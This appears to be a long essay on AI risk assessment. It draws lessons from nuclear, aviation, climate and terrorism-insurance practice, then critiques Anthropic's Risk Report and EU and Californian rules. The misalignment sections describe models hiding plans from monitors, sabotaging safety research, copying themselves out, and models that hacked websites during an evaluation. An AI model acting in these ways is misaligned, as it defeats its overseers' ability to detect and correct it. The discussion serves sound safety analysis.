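Nuclear engineers' most important advantage over AI developers is probably that the accidents they analyze have a physical step in common. A general-purpose model can contribute to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a financial crash, which have no such step in common. A company can sometimes create a common step for a particular system, for example by making every change its agent proposes pass through one permission system.

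### The Lewis review

The study's executive summary put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. After heavy criticism, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a seven-member review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were nevertheless "certain that the error bands are understated", though they could not say by how much. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the original analysts had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards. Other errors made the estimate too pessimistic, such as giving operators no credit for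 improvising during an accident.

Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound. They wrote that no fault tree can be complete, and that analysts should instead show that what they leave out contributes little to the risk. Where data were poor, they advised analysts to state the limits of their knowledge and give only bounds, which is similar to the argument for credal sets. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

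Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply by consultants, concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. So the study's ranges were too narrow even according to a defence of it. The accident record up to 2011 casts doubt on the claim about the average. Dividing the study's figure by 12 gives one core melt in 240,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of two or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 0.2%, but there were two, not counting Chernobyl. The study's original estimate fits that record within its uncertainty factor of 5.

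In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. It told Congress that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but that it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

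Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the signs. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of total risk, because the study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's priorities did not reflect this finding.

The same may be true of AI risk models. In the agent's fault tree, destructive commands caused more outages than floods of requests. The Bayesian network raised the rate for destructive commands from 0.5 to 2.7 per 10,000 tasks, which did not change that ranking but took the total from well within the limit to well over it.

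### What nuclear regulators do with the numbers now

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Under guidance first issued in 1998, it will consider a plant owner's request for a change, such as testing a pump less often, if the change raises the yearly probability of core damage by less than 1 in 1,000,000. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000. In either case, the owner must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection, so a favourable calculation cannot justify removing the containment building.

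British nuclear inspectors use probability to decide what belongs in the worst-case set. A plant's design-basis analysis can generally leave out internal faults expected less than about once in 100,000 years and natural hazards expected less than once in 10,000 years. Separate analyses cover the rarer events. This is a good model for AI because it lets people challenge where the boundary of the set is drawn.

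But these rules depend on thousands of reactor-years of operating data and on regulators who can inspect a plant and shut it down. AI companies could collect plenty of data on common failures from their logs, although frequent model updates would make older records less relevant. No American federal regulator has comparable powers over AI developers.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators based their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk, or one failure in a billion hours.

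The target therefore depends on a rough count of the ways to fail. If there were 1,000, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be ten times what the regulators intended. Nobody has a comparable count for a general-purpose AI system.

Regulators add a worst-case rule that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. This rule protects against mistakes in the probabilities, but only if engineers recognise which failures are catastrophic. Boeing had classified the fault in the 737 MAX's flight software as less than catastrophic, and let the software depend on one sensor.

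Aviation regulators assess software by how engineers developed it rather than by a measured failure rate, which would take billions of hours of testing to confirm. The main standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical software. For example, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every condition that can affect a decision. Inspectors can check this work before an aircraft flies. Meeting the objectives does not prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, but airliners have a very good safety record, and accident investigators independent of the manufacturers have helped to correct mistakes.

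Little of this applies to a neural network, because nobody can trace its billions of parameters to written requirements. The company could apply the standard's approach to the ordinary software around its agent, such as the permission system and the rate limiter. This would also partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases include too little about engineering decisions.

### As low as reasonably practicable

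In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed replacing the list of credible accidents with a curve that set the highest acceptable probability for each size of radioactive release. Wellock explains that Farmer bent the curve to be stricter on large accidents because he thought the public feared one large accident more than many small ones.

British safety regulators combine numerical limits with the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. They generally regard a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. Below about 1 in a million, they usually require little further reduction. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

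Meeting the limit is therefore not enough. British law applies the principle to people's safety, but the same reasoning works for outages. Suppose the agent performs a million tasks a year and causes 0.7 outages per 10,000, which is within its limit. Its 70 outages cost $100,000 each, or $7 million in total. A second approval check that prevents half of them saves $3.5 million. If the check costs $1 million a year, the company should clearly add it. If it costs $5 million, the company might still have to add it, because the cost exceeds the benefit but perhaps not grossly.

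This principle suits deep uncertainty fairly well because it keeps up the pressure to improve safety even when nobody trusts the estimate of total risk. British companies usually satisfy it by following recognised good practice, and calculate costs and benefits only where that is not enough. Good practice for AI agents is still new and changes quickly, so an AI developer would have to do more of the reasoning itself.

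### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. These are the main terms for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
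| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, with no distribution specified. Confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

The IPCC's 2021 report shows why both scales are useful. It found that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the planet by 2°C to 5°C in the long run, with high confidence in the lower figure but only medium confidence in the upper one. With very high emissions, sea level would likely rise by about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. The report also included a rise approaching 2 metres, with low confidence and no assigned probability, because deep uncertainty about ice sheets meant it could not be ruled out. Someone designing a sea wall can treat 2 metres as a worst case even though its probability is unknown.

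After 10,000 clean tests, the company calculated a 63% or 84% probability that the agent met its limit, depending on the prior. Because 63% is just too low for "likely", the company could report that the agent more likely than not meets the limit, with low confidence because the tests may not resemble the live work. Putting the percentages next to the words would help, since experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers take "very likely" to mean much less than 90%.

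The IPCC can draw on a large scientific literature and many outside reviewers. Research on AI risk has less of both. But a confidence scale does not require operating data or bounded failure modes, so it is probably the easiest of these practices for AI developers to copy. The scale does not determine whether low confidence is a reason to refuse deployment.

### Robust decision making and info-gap in public planning

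Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, starts with a few candidate plans and simulates each in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. A statistical search then looks for a simple description of the futures in which a plan fails. Planners use this description to improve the plan or decide what to monitor.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, whose water seven states share. The states could discuss which combinations of low flow and long drought would leave them short of water without first agreeing on a climate forecast. London's flood planners used a related approach for the Thames estuary. Their plan includes options for a sea-level rise of up to 2.7 metres by 2100, and they use monitoring to help decide when to build them.

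For the agent, let ε be the chance that the tests do not apply and *f* the number of failures per 10,000 tasks if they do not. With the Jeffreys prior, the agent with full access exceeds its limit whenever

ε × (*f* − 0.5) > 0.5

This happens when *f* is above 10.5 if ε is 5%, the company's earlier figure, and when *f* is above 50.5 if ε is 1%. Reviewers who disagree about the values of ε and *f* can still agree on this formula, and then discuss whether they think the agent is above or below the threshold.

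*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* recommends robust decision making for AI and proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and governments would file their planned responses to a set of scenarios. It also warns that AI harms lack clear categories and that institutions in older fields took decades of practice to develop. A more basic obstacle is the lack of a good predictive model. Water planners have hydrological models that predict reservoir levels reasonably well, but nobody has a comparable model of how society would respond to a more capable AI system. Robust decision making is more promising for a single deployment than for national AI policy.

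Info-gap has reached public bodies mainly through researchers. Scientists at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory carried out the groundwater contamination study described earlier, but no regulator appears to require the method. One likely reason is that regulators want a limit that applies equally to everyone. A required robustness of 3 would hold applicants to different standards if each chose its own nominal estimate and unit of error.

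### Pricing hypothetical attacks

Insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they had too little data to price it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer this coverage. After a large certified attack, each insurer first pays losses of up to 20% of its relevant yearly premiums. The government pays 80% of the rest, with total payments capped at $100 billion a year. The government later recovers some or all of its share through surcharges on commercial policies.

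The Treasury also makes larger insurers estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes this year's scenario, a combined physical attack and cyberattack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The insurers received assumptions about deaths, injuries and damage, and their estimates totalled about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from cyber losses. Last year's scenario, in Newark, New Jersey, totalled about $1.5 billion.

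The insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, but not how likely it is. The exercise therefore resembles a worst-case analysis of a few chosen scenarios. The Treasury separately simulates thousands of cyberattacks to estimate probabilities. One of its scenarios is the mass revocation of security certificates, which resembles the agent's mistake with an expired certificate, but on a far larger scale.

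*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar yearly exercise for AI catastrophes. It argues that war games already produce AI scenarios but not systematic estimates of the losses, which insurers have the staff and computers to make. Writing the scenarios would be useful even without the estimates, because it prompts people to think of countermeasures. Writing them is also meant to discourage people from inferring future risks only from past experience, a tendency described in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025).

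One objection is that an AI catastrophe, unlike an attack on one town, could be global and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the harm would still be mostly of kinds insurers already study, such as the effects of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001, and that the existing programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. That cost seems low enough to justify the experiment.

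The case for the terrorism programme as a proven model is weaker. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018) described it as successful "yet somewhat untested" in the title of their review, and nobody has compared the insurers' estimates with a real attack on the same scale. AI also lacks the past loss data that would help check such estimates, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out. Some losses may be too large for insurers to pay, however well they estimate them. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors of this.

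A direct copy would also leave out liability claims. The Treasury has excluded them in every year except 2020 because it is hard to predict whom victims would sue. After an AI catastrophe, claims against the developer could be among the largest losses, so an AI version would need to include them.

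## How AI developers and AI rules state uncertainty

Frontier AI developers usually describe the risk from their models with words such as "low" or "unlikely" rather than probabilities, and the rules that apply to them allow this. The most detailed example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The 186-page report covers the models the company had on 15 July, including an internal one called Model 2.

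### Eight claims about misalignment

The first part of Anthropic's report covers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems uses that access to tamper with the systems or with the organisation's decisions. A resulting catastrophe might come much later, for example if the model had altered the results of safety research. Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that this risk is low.

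| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | low |
| 3 | The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about | very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts | low |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment would be mitigated | likely |
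| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment would be mitigated | somewhat likely |
| 7 | Threat modelling | sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | low |

A model with covert capabilities could evade the oversight Anthropic relies on, for instance by planning something without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Misalignment is pervasive if it affects a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it.

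Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. The risk from each is a product of three terms:

P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The sum of the three products is the risk from the threats Anthropic has listed. Claim 7 covers threats missing from the list, and claim 8 covers deliberate sabotage. Anthropic concludes that the risk from the listed threats is very low, then raises the grade to "low" because it has become less certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that claim 8 would have kept the total at "low" or higher anyway.

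This has the structure of a probabilistic risk assessment, with words instead of numbers. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but hard to use unless somebody can measure its terms.

### Grades without numbers

Anthropic defines terms such as "pervasive" and "severe" with some care, but none of the definitions that Mowshowitz paraphrases attaches a probability to a grade, so readers have to supply their own. On the climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" means anything up to 10%. "Somewhat likely" is not on that scale, but if it means 50% to 75%, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment whose harm nobody prevents could be as high as 5% (10% × 50%). A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat likely" to mean 75% gets 0.025% (0.1% × 25%). The two results differ by a factor of 200, and a regulator with a numerical limit could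 not tell which result to compare with that limit.

Verbal ratings are more useful for following one company over time. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August rating was "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The ratings rose each time, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

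The August change also shows a weakness of using only one scale. A company might move from "very low" to "low" because it has found a new danger, which calls for a safeguard, or because it trusts its earlier reasoning less, which calls for better evidence. The climate panel would have reported likelihood and confidence separately. Anthropic says it is less confident in claim 4 than in claim 3, so it could presumably also state its confidence in its overall verdict.

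### How much depends on the first claim

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence, and the conclusion it draws from each is weaker than the claim itself. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, and also "unlikely" given its alignment tests. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned, and also "somewhat unlikely" given what it knows about how it trained its current models.

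If the four lines of evidence were independent, they could together justify the stronger grade. For example, if "unlikely" leaves a 20% doubt and "somewhat unlikely" leaves 30%, all four would be wrong together only 0.36% of the time (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2). But most of this evidence consists of not having seen misalignment, which means little if the models can hide it. If there is a 10% chance that they have strong covert capabilities, and this would defeat all four lines, the combined doubt is about 10%, at the very top of the range for "very unlikely".

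Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, and lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it expects as a limitation of its assessment. Mowshowitz thinks claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so, and complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusion.

He rejects claim 6 outright. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, then it has already escaped detection, so the safeguards are unlikely to be working well. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Keep the 10% chance of covert capabilities, and suppose that:

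- without them, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1%, and safeguards would prevent 80% of the harm
- with them, the chance is 10%, and safeguards would prevent 10% of the harm

Averaged over both cases, safeguards would prevent 73% of the harm, which is more than "somewhat likely" suggests. But the formula requires the average for only the cases where the misalignment exists. The model has covert capabilities in more than half of those, which lowers the figure to 43%. Claim 6 could still be right with other numbers, but anyone defending it has to assume that claim 3 is wrong.

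Part of the argument for claim 5 is that a misaligned model would have to try many times before causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring caught 5% of attempts at random, it would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50. The calculation fails if all 50 happen where nobody is monitoring. In a recent example from Mowshowitz, models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

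### The claim that the list is long enough

Claim 7 is Anthropic's answer to the problem of unknown unknowns. The company lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might:

- hold back effort on safety research, or sabotage particular projects
- plant code or training data that helps future misaligned models
- copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside the company
- undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

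Anthropic deserves credit for stating separately that these eight pathways are enough, because most risk assessments leave that claim unstated. Its argument for the claim is much thinner than its other arguments. It is essentially that the company looked hard for other pathways and judged that no others were needed.

Mowshowitz considers the list useful but not sufficient. He compares it with machine learning, where good results count only on a held-out test set, meaning examples the developers did not use while building the system. Anthropic designed its safeguards with these eight pathways in mind, so showing that the safeguards work against them is little evidence that they would work against a ninth. He also objects that the threat model concerns intentional harm. He thinks most of the harm was incidental in a recent OpenAI incident that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing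 AI models.

Anthropic could create something like a held-out set by asking outsiders to write down pathways before they see its list. If 20 independent suggestions were all on the list, the rule of thumb for clean tests would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 15% of such suggestions fall outside it. This would be weak support, but better than the company's own judgement, and even one suggestion missing from the list would be useful.

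### A low risk and an inadequate argument

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In its October 2026 review of the misalignment claims, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

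That doubt about detection is the most damaging of these findings, because a rating of "low" risk is informative only if the same methods would have rated a dangerous model differently. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the risk is high, and the methods rate low-risk models "low" 95% of the time. If they also rate high-risk models "low" 10% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the reader's probability to under 3%. If they do so 70% of the time, it reduces that probability only to about 16%.

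In February, Anthropic reported that the risk of AI automating research and development was "very low", based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with that rating, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In March, METR (2026) had also questioned the reasoning in a report on sabotage by the same model, and the sensitivity of the alignment assessment behind it.

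A system can therefore be safe enough even if its safety case is inadequate. A regulator who followed the assurance tradition would have sent the February report back, even if they believed its conclusion. The quality of the safety case matters even when everybody agrees about the risk, because the same methods will be used on the next model, for which outside evidence may be less reassuring.

METR's reason for agreeing in October will also weaken as models improve, because it is an inability argument. If safeguards and alignment training have added little confidence, little will remain when that argument fails. Google DeepMind's researchers made the same kind of argument in 2025, proposing that a model which fails their tests of stealth and situational awareness is almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming. "Almost certainly" expresses high confidence for an argument that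 relies on the tests having drawn out everything the model can do.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own measures gave mixed results. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress on a general index of capability. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

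When the evidence doesn't settle whether a threshold has been crossed, the result depends on whether the company must show that it has been crossed or that it hasn't. A company that acts only once it is sure the threshold has been crossed will act late. Under gamma-maximin, the company would usually treat the threshold as crossed if crossing it unprepared would be much worse than taking precautions too early, which seems right for a threshold meant as an early warning.

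### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a broader complaint about the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which it examines in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. All three writers are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous, but the paper gives their own views, not the institute's.

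They found that no company stated in its framework how much residual risk it would accept, or described a process for estimating that risk. The companies planned for particular dangers they had identified, which doesn't establish how much danger remains in total. To illustrate this, the three writers add missing words to the companies' sentences. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose risks of severe harm, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". They also argue that companies treat test results as an upper limit on what a model can do, though the results establish only a lower limit.

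Collman and colleagues' best example comes from Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company promised to make a compelling case that no threat model it had left out posed a substantial risk, but the same policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because Anthropic did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. Anthropic could justify the omission by arguing that the risk from persuasion is below some stated percentage, but it had not tried to.

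They also explain why a nearly complete list of possible failures may not make a system safe. If failures arrived at random, covering 99% of the ways a system could fail might prevent most accidents. But attackers in computer security look for the remaining 1%, and a capable AI system might too. Mature industries assume that they have missed something. Petroleum companies, for example, distinguish risks they have formally documented from those they have not, and investigate near misses partly to document more risks.

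Their remedy is to put numbers on everything, including unknown threats, even if the numbers are guesses, and to revise them as knowledge improves. They expect people to dispute the figures and consider that an advantage, because hidden assumptions are harder to criticise. The same argument is made for using a single distribution, but it does not require one. They accept that an honest assessment would show great uncertainty where understanding is poor. A range of probabilities would show that uncertainty better than one guessed figure.

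Some of the criticism is out of date, because Anthropic's August report gives an overall verdict on the risk that remains after safeguards, and claim 7 at least addresses unlisted threats. The demand for a process that produces probabilities still applies. The criticism of incentives also still applies, because a company that expects an honest estimate to alarm investors and lawmakers has a reason to prefer wording that nobody can check.

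It is also unclear what a company will do when it lacks confidence. The policy that Collman and colleagues reviewed committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, but they noted that it had dropped an earlier promise to plan for such a pause. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the third version of the policy for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued more generally that a company at the frontier can do more to raise standards across the industry, and that Anthropic had accepted large commercial costs for safety.

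This is a better response to the accusation of bad faith than to the complaint about confidence. A company that commits to stopping when assurance is too weak bears the consequences of its own ignorance. Without that commitment, it may face none when it concludes "we cannot tell".

### What European and Californian rules require

The main European rules are in the EU's AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Measure 3.3 of the Code asks developers to model systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) using methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this phrase and that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is.

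The next measure calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a distribution, a range of percentages, or a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", so Anthropic's verbal grades would probably qualify. The Code also calls for a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests have failed to draw out a model's full abilities. It does not specify how large the margin should be. Info-gap analysis is well suited to the safety margin part of the Code.

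California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but sets no acceptable probability for one. It covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so a developer could comply without considering possibilities that nobody has listed.

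The results from the company's office agent show which kinds of statement would satisfy the two sets of rules, although neither set was written with such an agent in mind.

| Method | Example of a result for the agent | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | 1.45 expected failures per 10,000 tasks | accepts | accepts |
| Credal set | 0.98 to 1.95 expected failures | accepts, as a range | accepts |
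| Info-gap | the decision tolerates a 5% error | accepts as support for a safety margin, but still needs a probability | accepts |
| Worst-case set bound | loss of at most 2% of capacity | accepts as a limit on severity, but still needs a probability | accepts |

SB 53 accepts all four because it lets developers choose their method and regulates only whether they disclose and follow it. But a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise little there. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main policy and had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended this on grounds of flexibility too, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

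The Californian law's most promising provision on uncertainty is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer calculated a range of 0.98 to 1.95 against a limit of 1 and published only the 0.98, a court might well consider that misleading. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it would be very hard to prove that a grade such as "low" was false.

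### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so by itself it would not favour any of the four methods. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This proposal is the closest to the assurance tradition, and someone would have to decide how much confidence is enough for approval. Anthropic's February report would have satisfied a regulator that required only a low best estimate of risk, but not one that also required an adequate argument.

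The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both measures would reduce uncertainty, however developers describe it. Evaluators with inside access could check whether monitoring works as well as the company believes. Slower growth would make inability arguments stay valid longer, because a model only slightly more capable than the last one is less likely to have acquired an ability that nobody tested for. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. This would give developers a financial reason to estimate the whole range of possible losses, even if no regulator required an estimate.
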